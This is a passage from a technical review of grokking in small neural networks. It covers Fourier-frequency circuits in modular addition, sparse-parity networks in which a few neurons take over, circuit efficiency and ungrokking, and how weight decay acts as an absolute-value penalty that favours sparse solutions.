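Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. This sounds more impressive than it is, because a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means that the network already gave the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. The improvement is in confidence that the network hardly lacked. Still, it shows that the other 51 frequencies contributed nothing useful. The rise to 5.27 is much stronger evidence, since without the key-frequency signals the network did worse than one that gives every answer the same probability. Deleting even one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting any one of the others did no harm. (Other algorithms for modular addition also use waves, so deleting whole frequencies can't settle which of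 them the network runs.)

### The circuit forms before the spectrum sharpens

With the key frequencies identified, Nanda and colleagues went back through the saved checkpoints and divided training into three phases:

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Still high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
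| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient (Fourier basis) | Nearly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

The generalising circuit thus formed well before the test loss dropped. The training and test losses barely changed during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, but the excluded loss rose, which shows that the network was coming to rely on the key frequencies for training pairs it had already memorised. The test loss stayed high because the remains of the memorising solution still added large errors to the scores for unseen pairs. Keeping only the five key frequencies improved accuracy at these intermediate checkpoints, so part of the error came from noise outside those frequencies.

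However, the circuit formed gradually. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit was still getting stronger while the noise disappeared.

A circuit made of five frequencies can form without much effect on the Gini coefficient, because the coefficient depends on shares of the total and the memorising solution is spread over many frequencies. Suppose all 56 frequencies have magnitude 5. If the five key ones double to 10, the Gini coefficient rises only from 0 to 0.07. If the other 51 then shrink to 0.5, it rises to 0.57. The coefficient should therefore rise late and sharply if the circuit grows first and the other frequencies shrink later. Anyone who tracked only the Gini coefficient would have wrongly concluded that structure and generalisation appear at the same time.

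*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports that dominant frequencies also emerged during grokking in a transformer trained with p = 197.

### Other starting weights, primes and amounts of data

Nanda and colleagues repeated the main run four times with different random starting weights. Each network ended with three or four key frequencies, but the sets differed. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered it by 70 to 74%. All five networks, including the original, had memorised the training data by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between them. The Gini coefficient rose slowly and then quickly in every run.

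They then varied the set-up. The table gives the Gini coefficient in the Fourier basis for the embedding and for the combined weights from the neurons to the answers.

| Networks | Key frequencies | Gini, embedding | Gini, neurons to answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50% of pairs | 4–5 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.77–0.79 |
| 60–90% of pairs | 2–4 | 0.62–0.80 | 0.80–0.91 |
| Two layers | 3–5 | 0.55–0.68 | 0.71–0.80 |
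| p = 53, weight decay 5 | 3–4 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.68–0.80 |
| p = 109 | 4–5 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Dropout instead of weight decay | 5–9 | 0.19–0.26 | 0.45–0.56 |

The networks that trained on at least 60% of the pairs didn't grok. They generalised straight away, without first memorising, yet their spectra ended up about as concentrated as those of the networks that grokked, or more so. There was only one network for each amount of data, so the small differences mean little. But the few-frequency spectrum seems to come with the solution and not to depend on the delay or the cleanup seen in the grokking runs.

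The dropout networks are the exception, and they show that a network can generalise almost perfectly on this task without a sharply concentrated embedding. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, which forces the network to keep spare capacity. The three networks with a 50% dropout rate all had test accuracy above 99.95%, and two of them had test losses below 10⁻⁸, the lowest in the comparison. Yet the embeddings of those two had Gini coefficients of only 0.25 and 0.26. Random weights would score about 0.04, so these embeddings are somewhat concentrated, but far less than those of the weight-decay networks. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout makes redundancy necessary and that these networks may also have needed longer training.

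The researchers never saw grokking with an ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of each weight and tends to push individual weights to zero. They speculate that it encourages the wrong kind of sparsity. A wave has few zeros, so pushing individual weights to zero may make waves hard for a network to build. Their networks also didn't grok without weight decay or any other penalty, and the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that no circuit formed.

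Grokking also depended on the size of the prime. With p = 53, the network generalised only after the researchers raised weight decay from 1 to 5. With p = 401, they saw no grokking, because networks trained on 20% or 30% of the pairs generalised immediately and those trained on 5% or 10% never did.

### Why each neuron ends up with one frequency

Nanda and colleagues described the single-frequency neurons but didn't derive them. He, Wang and colleagues tried to derive them using a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, no attention and p = 23. Each neuron has 23 incoming weights, which it applies to both inputs, and 23 outgoing weights. When they trained the network on the complete addition table, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights became cosine waves of the same frequency. The outgoing wave's phase (its starting angle) was twice that of the incoming wave.

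The doubling has a simple explanation if one replaces ReLU with squaring. (This is less drastic than it sounds, since swapping the function in the trained network left its accuracy at 100%.) With incoming weights cos(wj + φ) for each number j, the neuron's activation is

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = 2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) × (1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ))

The sum a + b appears with phase 2φ. Multiplying by an outgoing weight cos(wc + 2φ) produces a term in cos(w(a + b − c)), the same cosine as in Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, and φ drops out of it. The remaining terms still depend on φ, so they largely cancel when summed over many neurons with different phases. The cancellation isn't perfect, and the factor containing a − b leaves false peaks at the answers 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the right answer.

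At the start of training, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of all 11 available frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues worked out how each frequency's magnitude changes while the weights are small. Write α for its magnitude in the incoming weights, β for its magnitude in the outgoing weights, and D for the misalignment, the gap between the outgoing phase and twice the incoming phase. Then, approximately,

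rate of change of α = 2p × αβ × cos D

rate of change of β = p × α² × cos D

Training also turns the phases so that D moves towards zero. Larger and better-aligned frequencies grow faster, and their growth speeds up as they get larger. The paper calls this a competition, although the frequencies don't affect each other, since none appears in another's equations. Suppose two frequencies are already aligned, α is √2 times β in both (the ratio towards which growth drives them), and one starts 10% larger. By the time the smaller one has grown tenfold, the larger one has grown a hundredfold.

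He, Wang and colleagues proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability. In their simulations, a larger starting magnitude also made a frequency more likely to dominate. Each neuron's frequency therefore depends on its random starting weights, which fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that different starting weights led to different key frequencies.

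These equations contain no weight decay, so lowering the loss is enough to concentrate a neuron on one frequency. However, they apply only to early training on the complete addition table, with squared activations and small weights. With ReLU, some magnitude leaks from the winning frequency into its multiples, such as three and five times that frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the analysis presupposes that waves are relevant to the task because it is written in the Fourier basis from the start. The paper instead tries to derive the dominant waves from statistics of the training data. The objection is fair about where the waves come from, but it does not undermine the account of how one frequency wins out over the others.

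### What changes when part of the table is missing

To produce grokking, He, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. The missing pairs disrupt the competition between frequencies. By step 2,200, when the network had memorised its training data, each neuron they displayed had a leading frequency, but others were still noticeable. The average IPR per neuron had already risen substantially.

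The test loss then fell sharply. He, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss gradient, which kept enlarging the leading frequency, and to weight decay, which removed the others at the same time. Around step 10,000 the training loss was close to zero, so the gradient had little further effect. Weight decay then dominated, and test accuracy rose slowly to 100% during a long cleanup. The researchers infer the roles of the gradient and weight decay from how the loss, the IPR and the size of the weights changed together, which is plausible but less direct than an ablation.

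This is also a mild form of grokking. The network treats its two inputs identically, so (5, 9) and (9, 5) always get the same answer. Once it had memorised the training pairs, it could also answer their mirror images, so its test accuracy was already about 70%. With p = 23 and a quarter of the table held back, only about 37 test pairs have no mirror image in the training data, and the delayed generalisation is limited to these. During memorisation, the network first learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero. It learned those pairs afterwards.

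In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the sum of squared weights fell steadily during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, as the test loss dropped. In He, Wang and colleagues' network, by contrast, the average norm (the square root of a sum of squared weights) kept growing throughout the steep fall in test loss and began to fall only in the final stage, so a network can generalise while its weights are still growing.

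The difference has two likely causes. He, Wang and colleagues started with small weights, which had to grow before the network could give confident answers. Their weight decay was also weaker than its setting of 2 suggests, because with their learning rate of 0.0001 it shrinks each weight by only 0.02% per step, a fifth of the rate in Nanda and colleagues' run. In any case, the norm is a poor substitute for the spectrum itself, because it is a total that can rise while most frequencies shrink, as long as the leading one grows fast enough.

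### Sparse neurons in a network that uses every frequency

The single-frequency neurons in He, Wang and colleagues' network, which was trained on the complete table, together used all 11 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of 56, so only the transformer is sparse as a whole.

Using more frequencies separates the right answer more clearly from the wrong ones. He, Wang and colleagues built networks by hand from 128 neurons of fixed strength and varied the number of frequencies. The average loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. There must therefore be some other reason why the transformer ended up with only five.

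The missing training data alone does not seem to explain why the transformer's spectrum concentrated, although it saw only 30% of its table. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) used the same share of pairs and the same weight decay setting of 1 as Nanda and colleagues, with p = 97 and a single hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons. The network grokked, but its neurons' frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all 48 available.

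The embedding is a better candidate. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, all the neurons use the same 128 numbers per input symbol, so they share whatever frequencies the embedding contains. In the other two networks, each neuron has its own input weights, so one neuron's frequency doesn't directly limit another's. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports this idea. It tested a transformer and two networks without attention, all with learned embeddings and p = 97, and found that all three embeddings were concentrated on a few frequencies after grokking. The explanation is tentative, because each network was run only once and these networks differ in several ways besides their embeddings. If it is correct, a small set of key frequencies is partly a consequence of the architecture, while one frequency per neuron is the more general pattern.

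### Structure that the concentration measures miss

To see how early the Fourier structure appears, Swaroop saved a checkpoint when training accuracy first reached 99%. The network had memorised the training pairs by then, but its accuracy on held-out pairs was zero. For each neuron he computed a periodicity score, the magnitude of the strongest frequency divided by the average magnitude. The average score at this checkpoint was 2.6, within the range of 2 to 3 for random weights. In the three runs for which he gives the count, none of the 256 neurons passed his threshold of 7.5. By the end of training the average was 14.4, and about 233 neurons passed.

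He then tried something different on the same early checkpoint:

1. For each neuron, find the strongest frequency in its incoming weights, however weak.
2. Read off the phases of the waves in its incoming and outgoing weights.
3. Throw away the actual weights and replace them with perfect waves that have this frequency and these phases, all of the same height.
4. Test the rebuilt network on the held-out pairs.

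The rebuilt networks answered an average of 85% of the held-out pairs correctly over 15 runs. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, the rate for guessing. So the early weights must already contain frequencies and phases that fit together, since the procedure doesn't create the ability to add on its own. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an existing algorithm.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The procedure supplies much of the algorithm, because it assigns each neuron exactly one frequency, removes everything else and makes all the waves equally strong. When Swaroop kept the heights and biases that the network had learned, accuracy fell to 55%. Cleaning up a faint statistical tendency in each neuron and adding the results over 256 neurons can give a good answer that the original network never comes close to giving. A safer conclusion is that the weights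 contain most of the information needed for the algorithm before the network runs it successfully.

The gap is even clearer in Swaroop's runs with wrong labels. When he replaced 30% of the training answers with random wrong ones, the network never generalised and finished with 0.4% accuracy on held-out pairs. Rebuilding the network from perfect waves gave 95.8%.

A network could also improve its weights while its Fourier sparsity went down, because the best waveform may not be a cosine. He, Wang and colleagues' incoming weights followed cosines closely, but Swaroop's looked more like square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. (His 85% figure uses square waves for the incoming weights and cosines for the outgoing ones. Cosines for both gave 81%.) A square wave contains odd multiples of its main frequency as well as that frequency itself, so its IPR is only about ⅔ even after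 merging sines and cosines. Yet in Swaroop's handmade ReLU networks, square incoming waves worked slightly better than cosines (98.5% against 97.9% with 256 neurons).

The three studies give different results for when concentration starts. At the end of memorisation, Nanda and colleagues' Gini coefficient had hardly moved and Swaroop's periodicity score was still at the level of random weights, but He, Wang and colleagues' IPR had clearly risen. He, Wang and colleagues' network trained on 75% of its table and the other two on 30%, so its early training was much closer to training on the complete table, where the frequencies compete undisturbed. This probably explains much of the difference, though the studies also used different measures and networks.

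An early signal isn't enough to show that a circuit is forming. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 small transformers on modular multiplication and similar tasks and measured how many neurons had the same strongest wave. For multiplication, this agreement reached his threshold after memorisation but before generalisation in 35 of 39 networks with p = 59 and p = 97, and in 12 of 20 with p = 113. But memorisation also came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider margin on average than the agreement did. The timing of the agreement was only weakly related to when a network grokked (rank correlation 0.18).

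## Sparse parity: a few neurons take over

In sparse parity, the correct answer is the product of k fixed bits out of n. After grokking, a few neurons determine the network's output, and sorting the neurons by size is enough to find them. This requires no change of basis, whereas a trained modular-addition network looks sparse only after a Fourier transform.

### Progress that the error rate hides

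Barak and colleagues mostly trained their networks on fresh random strings at every step, so there was nothing to memorise. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. The researchers found good evidence that training was not a blind search that eventually got lucky. A blind search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, yet none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Runs that began from the same weights also took similar amounts of time, even when they saw different examples.

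Their explanation is that the gradient favours the right bits from the beginning. For example, a single ReLU neuron might read five bits, two of which matter, with all its weights starting at 1 and a loss equal to minus the right answer times the neuron's output. Averaged over all 32 strings, the first step raises each of the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the step size and lowers each of the other three by 1/16. One neuron can't compute the parity, but its gradient separates the bits that matter from those that don't. With more bits, the difference gets smaller and takes many examples to detect. Barak and colleagues' proof for ReLU networks covers only an even number of relevant bits and special starting weights, though in their experiments networks also learned three-bit parities from ordinary random weights.

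They made the progress visible by tracking the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It grew gradually while the error stayed flat. When they instead fixed the training set at far fewer than nᵏ strings and added weight decay, the networks grokked. Merrill and colleagues used 1,000 strings for n = 40 and k = 3, where nᵏ is 64,000.

### Six or eight neurons out of a thousand

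Merrill and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on batches of 32 strings, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. They used the hinge loss, which for a score f(x) and a right answer y of +1 or −1 is

loss = max(0, 1 − y × f(x))

The hinge loss is zero only when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, so a string that the network already gets right can still change the weights. The researchers trained five networks, each with its own training set and starting weights, and tested all of them on the same 100 strings. With only 100 test strings, a network that got 3% of all strings wrong would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect score.

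As test accuracy jumped from chance to 100%, the active neuron count (the number of the network's largest neurons needed to reproduce all its answers) fell by orders of magnitude. Three of the five networks ended with 6 active neurons and the other two with 8. The same pattern appeared with a tenth of the weight decay and with k = 4.

They then traced the finished network's surviving neurons back through training and compared them with all the other neurons and with a random group of the same size. (A random group of eight has only about a 6% chance of containing any of the eight survivors, so it is in effect a sample of the other neurons.) The three groups had similar average norms until shortly before the jump, when the survivors grew rapidly and most other neurons shrank slowly.

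The researchers also measured agreement, the share of test strings on which a group of neurons, working alone, gives the same answer as the full network. At the jump, the survivors began to give the same answers as the full network. Agreement then fell for the other neurons, even though they made up more than 99% of the total. Most of the neurons that were largest at the end of memorisation were not among the survivors. They grew slightly before the jump and then shrank towards zero. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one, and they think the survivors' growth in norm probably caused the change in the network's answers. That is plausible, but they observed the growth and didn't intervene on it.

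Measuring agreement with the full network also makes it hard to tell when the circuit formed. At the jump, the full network's test answers change from guesses to correct answers, so the surviving neurons' agreement with it would rise even if they had already been right on their own for some time. Scoring these neurons against the correct answers at each checkpoint would show whether they became accurate at the jump or earlier, much as restricted loss does for the key frequencies in modular addition.

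A neuron's weights can also change while their norm stays nearly flat. Suppose a neuron has 40 incoming weights of size 0.1. If the three weights from the relevant bits grow to 0.3 and the other 37 shrink to 0.06, the norm only rises from 0.632 to 0.635, but the relevant bits' share of the squared weights rises from 7.5% to 67%. So the late, sudden norm growth that Merrill and colleagues found is compatible with the gradual progress that Barak and colleagues found.

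Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found another change that comes before the jump. They reused the parity set-up with a different optimiser, AdamW, and selected runs with a clear plateau. During the plateau they briefly raised or lowered weight decay, then restored it and recorded when the network generalised. Early changes shifted that time in no consistent order. Later changes shifted it in proportion to their size, with increases bringing generalisation forward and decreases delaying it, even though test accuracy was still at chance. After late changes, the network also tended to reach much the same solution as the original, in that test loss rose little along a straight line between the two sets of weights. They saw this in 24 parity runs. By the later part of the plateau, training seems largely to have settled which solution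 it will reach, and weight decay mainly affects how soon.

### How growth makes a network sparser

A network can become sparse when some of its weights grow, because sparsity depends on how large neurons are relative to each other. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights both have magnitude r, its effect on the score is proportional to r².

A network might start with 1,000 neurons at r = 1, after which six grow to r = 5 and the other 994 shrink to r = 0.1. Each of the six now has an effect of up to 25 units on the score, or up to 150 together. The other 994 have an effect of at most 0.01 each, or less than 10 together even if they all change the score in the same direction. Unless the six nearly cancel each other out, deleting the rest can't change the answer. The sum of all squared weights has fallen from 2,000 to about 320, even though the six neurons have grown.

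Weight decay shrinks neurons gradually. If it works in the usual way, Merrill and colleagues' settings remove 0.1% of each weight per step, or about 3% per epoch. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) repeated the task with the same settings, 20 runs at a time. On average, the plain network had perfect training accuracy by epoch 70 and perfect test accuracy by epoch 137. Over those 67 epochs, a neuron with no gradient to counteract the decay would shrink to about 12% of its size, and its effect on the score would fall to about 1.4%.

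Leon mainly studied seven mechanisms, loosely modelled on the brain, that he could switch on or off. Two of them accounted for most of the effect. One keeps only 35% of the connections from inputs to neurons and revises the selection every ten epochs. The other adjusts each neuron's threshold so that the neuron activates at close to a target rate. The network reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 43 with the first alone and at epoch 69 with the second alone. With both, it reached perfect training accuracy at epoch 19 and perfect test accuracy at epoch 22, and it ended with about 7 active neurons. So a small circuit can form with hardly any delay between fitting the training data and generalising. Similarly, the modular-addition networks trained on most of their table ended up with few frequencies without grokking.

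### Three ways to compute a three-bit parity

Merrill and colleagues compared their counts of 6 and 8 with networks one can write down by hand. Here, x₁, x₂ and x₃ denote the relevant bits.

The simplest construction uses eight neurons, one for each pattern the three bits can take. For a pattern s₁, s₂, s₃, one can use the neuron

ReLU(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ − 2)

The sum inside is 3 − 2 = 1 if all three bits match the pattern and negative otherwise, so the neuron switches on only for its own pattern. Its outgoing weight is the right answer for that pattern, s₁ × s₂ × s₃. This is still a lookup table, but it ignores the 37 irrelevant bits, so eight entries cover about a trillion strings. Logicians say that a rule written as a list of the cases in which it holds is in disjunctive normal form.

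The second construction saves two neurons:

| Neuron | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) | +10 |
| ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2) | +10 |
| ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2) | +10 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 2) | +10 |
| ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9) | −1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃ − 9) | −1 |

The first four neurons detect the four patterns whose answer is +1. The last two each cover two of the patterns whose answer is −1, but less precisely. The fifth neuron, for example, switches on whenever x₃ is +1 and at least one of the other bits is −1. For (+1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1) it outputs 1 and the score is −1, which is correct. It also switches on for (−1, −1, +1), where the right answer is +1. Its output of 3 is subtracted from the score, but the second neuron adds 10, so the score is 7. Over all eight patterns, the score is −1 whenever the answer is −1, and 7 or 10 whenever it is +1.

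The third construction needs only four neurons because it doesn't look at patterns at all. It adds up the three bits. Their sum X can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the right answer alternates between −1 and +1 as X goes up. One neuron always outputs 1, and the score is

1 + 2 × ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

| X | Right answer | ReLU(X − 1) | ReLU(X + 1) | ReLU(−X − 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
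| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | +1 |

The constant neuron only makes up for the missing output bias. Excluding that neuron leaves three, which matches the minimum of k ReLU neurons that Barak and colleagues state for a k-bit parity.

None of the five trained networks got down to four neurons, so their circuits are small without being minimal. Researchers often expect late training to find the simplest solution, and here it stopped at something at least half as large again as a known alternative. (The active neuron count might also miss the four-neuron solution. The constant neuron needs no incoming weights, only a bias, so a ranking that ignores biases would put it last.)

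### What the surviving neurons compute

Merrill and colleagues speculate that their networks use a variant of the first two constructions, based only on the neuron counts. Five networks had counts of 6 or 8 and none had 7, which fits this idea. Leon's results fit it less well, because some of his configurations averaged 9, 11 or even 24 active neurons, which would be impossible if every run ended with 6 or 8. However, his added mechanisms may change which circuit is best. Four-bit parity would be a better test, since one neuron per pattern would then take 16 neurons. Merrill and colleagues ran that case but report only that it was consistent with their other observations.

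Different algorithms can also need the same number of neurons. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, construct another network with one neuron per pattern, but with a different activation. For three bits, this again takes eight neurons. Each neuron cubes its sum, s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃, and has the outgoing weight s₁ × s₂ × s₃. On the input (+1, +1, +1), the neurons for that pattern and its opposite each add 27, and the other six each subtract 1, for a score of 48. Every neuron responds to every input, so none detects a pattern, and the network computes the parity by adding up the weighted cubes.

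Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, examined the neurons themselves in networks of this second kind. A network's margin is the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers on its worst input. They worked out that if the margin is as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights, every nonzero neuron must have weights on the relevant bits only, all of the same size. They then trained a network whose neurons raise their sums to the fourth power on ten-bit strings with four relevant bits, and its largest neurons matched the prediction. This is much better evidence than a count, but the network had a different activation from Merrill and colleagues' and a weight penalty chosen to fit the theory.

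Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues studied the neural tangent kernel in *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*. The kernel measures how much a training step on one string would change the network's output on another. Its leading patterns were spurious while the network was overfitting, and later lined up with the relevant bits. This supports the view that the network comes to rely on the right inputs, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because several algorithms use those inputs.

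The three hand-built ReLU networks would be easy to tell apart by their weights. In the eight-neuron network, each neuron has a different combination of signs in its weights on the three relevant bits. In the six-neuron network, two neurons have a far larger weight on one bit than on the other two. In the four-neuron network, every neuron with nonzero weights on these bits has the same weight on all three. Merrill and colleagues report how many neurons survive, their norms and how well they agree with the full network, but not their weights.

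## Why weights concentrate: weight decay and the cost of a solution

On both modular addition and sparse parity, a few components grew while the rest shrank. Weight decay alone can't produce this pattern, because it shrinks every weight by the same fraction, which leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. The inequality must come from the loss gradient, which restores some weights as fast as they decay and lets others shrink, depending on how much they reduce the loss relative to their size.

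### Two solutions with different costs

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. Larger scores lower the training loss even when every answer is already right, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training settles where these two effects balance. If the network contains two circuits that both fit the training data, it can replace some of the less efficient circuit's output with output from the more efficient one, which shrinks the weights without changing the training loss.

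On this account, grokking occurs when one circuit generalises and another only memorises, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough by simulating two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. Both tables were right on the training data, but the memorising one was confidently wrong on the test data. When the generalising table had half the memorising table's weight norm and a slower start, the test loss fell late. When it had twice the norm, its strength never grew. When both tables were learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation does not explain why generalising circuits are learned more slowly in real networks, which the researchers list as an unsolved problem.

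Their argument for why the generalising circuit has a smaller weight-decay penalty depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, so its penalty grows with the dataset, while the generalising circuit's penalty stays the same because its rule already covers new examples. With only a handful of examples, memorising should have the smaller penalty. The two penalties should be equal at some larger, critical dataset size. The strength of weight decay shouldn't affect this size, because stronger decay raises both penalties in proportion.

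### Making a network lose the rule

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, with a one-layer transformer the same size as Nanda and colleagues'. They measured how large the weights had to be to give the right answer a certain score. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. To isolate generalising, they trained networks on large parts of the addition table and checked that more than 95% of the magnitude of the scores came from the waves of the addition algorithm. The memorising networks needed larger weights when they had more data, and the generalising networks didn't. But the size needed varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than the generalising ones. The researchers suspect that some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

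The most persuasive experiment reversed grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete table until they were always right, then continued training on a small part of it. If memorising a small dataset takes smaller weights than learning the rule, weight decay should remove a correct solution that the network already has. Below a certain dataset size, accuracy on the other pairs did fall almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. This change, which they call ungrokking, was sharp and came at nearly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and on most of them the turning point didn't depend on weight decay. If grokking were delayed only because training takes a long time to find the rule, there would be no reason to expect these results.

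Near the critical size, the two circuits might also coexist. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, about 12 to 16% of the table, and at least six finished with intermediate test accuracy. Another network, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs before its weight norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because training had produced a more efficient version of the circuit. The theory allows such mixtures but doesn't require them, so they are weaker evidence for it than ungrokking is.

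The critical size also depended on where training started. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% accuracy, while networks that started from the full solution reached the same level with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues concede that the concept is oversimplified. They also call their explanation incomplete, since networks can grok without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent has some further tendency to favour efficient circuits.

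Efficiency explains why one solution replaces another, but not why the more efficient solution should use few neurons, and a penalty on squared weights seems unlikely to explain that.

### How a penalty on squares can favour few neurons

Suppose the loss is lowest when some component has strength c and rises as ½(s − c)² when its strength s is different. Adding a penalty of ½λs² moves the best strength to c/(1 + λ). Adding a penalty of λs moves it to c − λ, or to zero if c is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1:

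| Penalty | Important component (c = 1) | Marginal component (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Square: ½λs² | 0.91 | 0.045 |
| Absolute value: λs | 0.90 | 0 |

The square penalty still leaves the important component 20 times as strong as the marginal one. Its push toward zero weakens as a component shrinks, so no component reaches zero. The absolute-value penalty pushes equally hard whatever the component's size, so it removes any component that lowers the loss by less than it raises the penalty.

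Weight decay penalises the squares of individual weights, but a neuron's effect depends on a product of weights from two layers. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w (counting the bias as one of them) and an outgoing weight a. Multiplying w by α and dividing a by α leaves the function unchanged, and the penalty on the neuron becomes

½ (α² ‖w‖² + a² / α²)

where ‖w‖ is the norm of w. The product of the two terms doesn't depend on α, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at α² = |a| / ‖w‖. The penalty is then

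|a| × ‖w‖

The product |aᵢ| × ‖wᵢ‖ is a neuron's strength, the amount by which it can affect the output. Among all the ways to write the same network, the smallest weight decay penalty is therefore Σ |aᵢ| × ‖wᵢ‖, which is an absolute-value penalty on the strengths of its neurons.

Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, trace the result to 1998 and say that it became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015. They don't apply decay to the biases, and they interpret the penalty geometrically for networks with one input. Each ReLU neuron adds a bend to the function's graph, |a| × |w| is how sharply the slope changes there, and weight decay penalises the total change in slope. There is then always a best solution with fewer neurons than training examples, not counting a straight line added to the function. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification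 of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) also points out that weight decay on two layers has the same minimum value as a group lasso, a standard penalty for removing whole groups of weights, and that rescaling neurons turns the solutions of one problem into solutions of the other.

All of these results describe the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. *PathProx*, a 2022 paper on training with weight decay, replaces the usual training steps with an algorithm built for the absolute-value form because that algorithm tends to find the sparse solutions that earlier work had proved exist.

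For ordinary gradient descent, one can see what happens to a neuron's strength from equations in Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*. Once a neuron's incoming and outgoing magnitudes are equal, its strength s follows

rate of change of s = 2s × (g − λ)

where g is how much the training loss would fall per unit of added strength. Neurons that survive settle where g = λ. A neuron only half as useful, with g = λ/2, shrinks exponentially towards zero without ever arriving. How sparse a network looks therefore depends partly on how long it has been training. In one of Swaroop's modular-addition networks, 37 of the 256 neurons still had no clear wave in their weights at the end, and switching off all the unstructured neurons lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. He stopped training once test accuracy passed 99.9%, so weight decay may simply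 not have had time to finish.

### Why copies can survive

An absolute-value penalty depends on total strength, not on how many neurons share it. A neuron of strength 1 has a = ‖w‖ = 1 and a penalty of ½(1 + 1) = 1. Two identical neurons of strength ½ each have a = ‖w‖ = 0.71 and a penalty of ½, and together they compute the same function. A hundred copies of strength 0.01 would also have a total penalty of 1.

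Training doesn't concentrate the weight in fewer copies either. Copies that point in the same direction have the same g, so they grow or shrink by the same percentage and keep their starting ratio. The penalty alone therefore can't explain why Merrill and colleagues' parity networks ended with 6 or 8 active neurons rather than 60. More likely, the surviving neurons started with some advantage in direction or size, which grew, or noise from training on small batches removed the duplicates.

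Combining neurons that point in different directions lowers the weight-decay penalty, provided they switch on for the same training examples and push the output the same way. If two such neurons each have strength ½ and their incoming weights are at right angles, their total strength is 1, but a single neuron of strength 0.71 can replace them on the training data. The replacement never needs more than the original total, because the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Turning both neurons to the combined direction lowers the penalty just as much as merging them, so weight decay can make a network simpler without reducing its number of neurons.

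Xu and colleagues observed this in a network of 200 ReLU neurons that learned a simple one-input function from four training points. The network fitted the points within a few hundred epochs, when its neurons' directions were still widely scattered. The neurons' strengths shrank and had almost stopped changing by epoch 16,000, but their directions kept converging into a few groups until the run ended at epoch 80,000. The test loss fell late, as in grokking.

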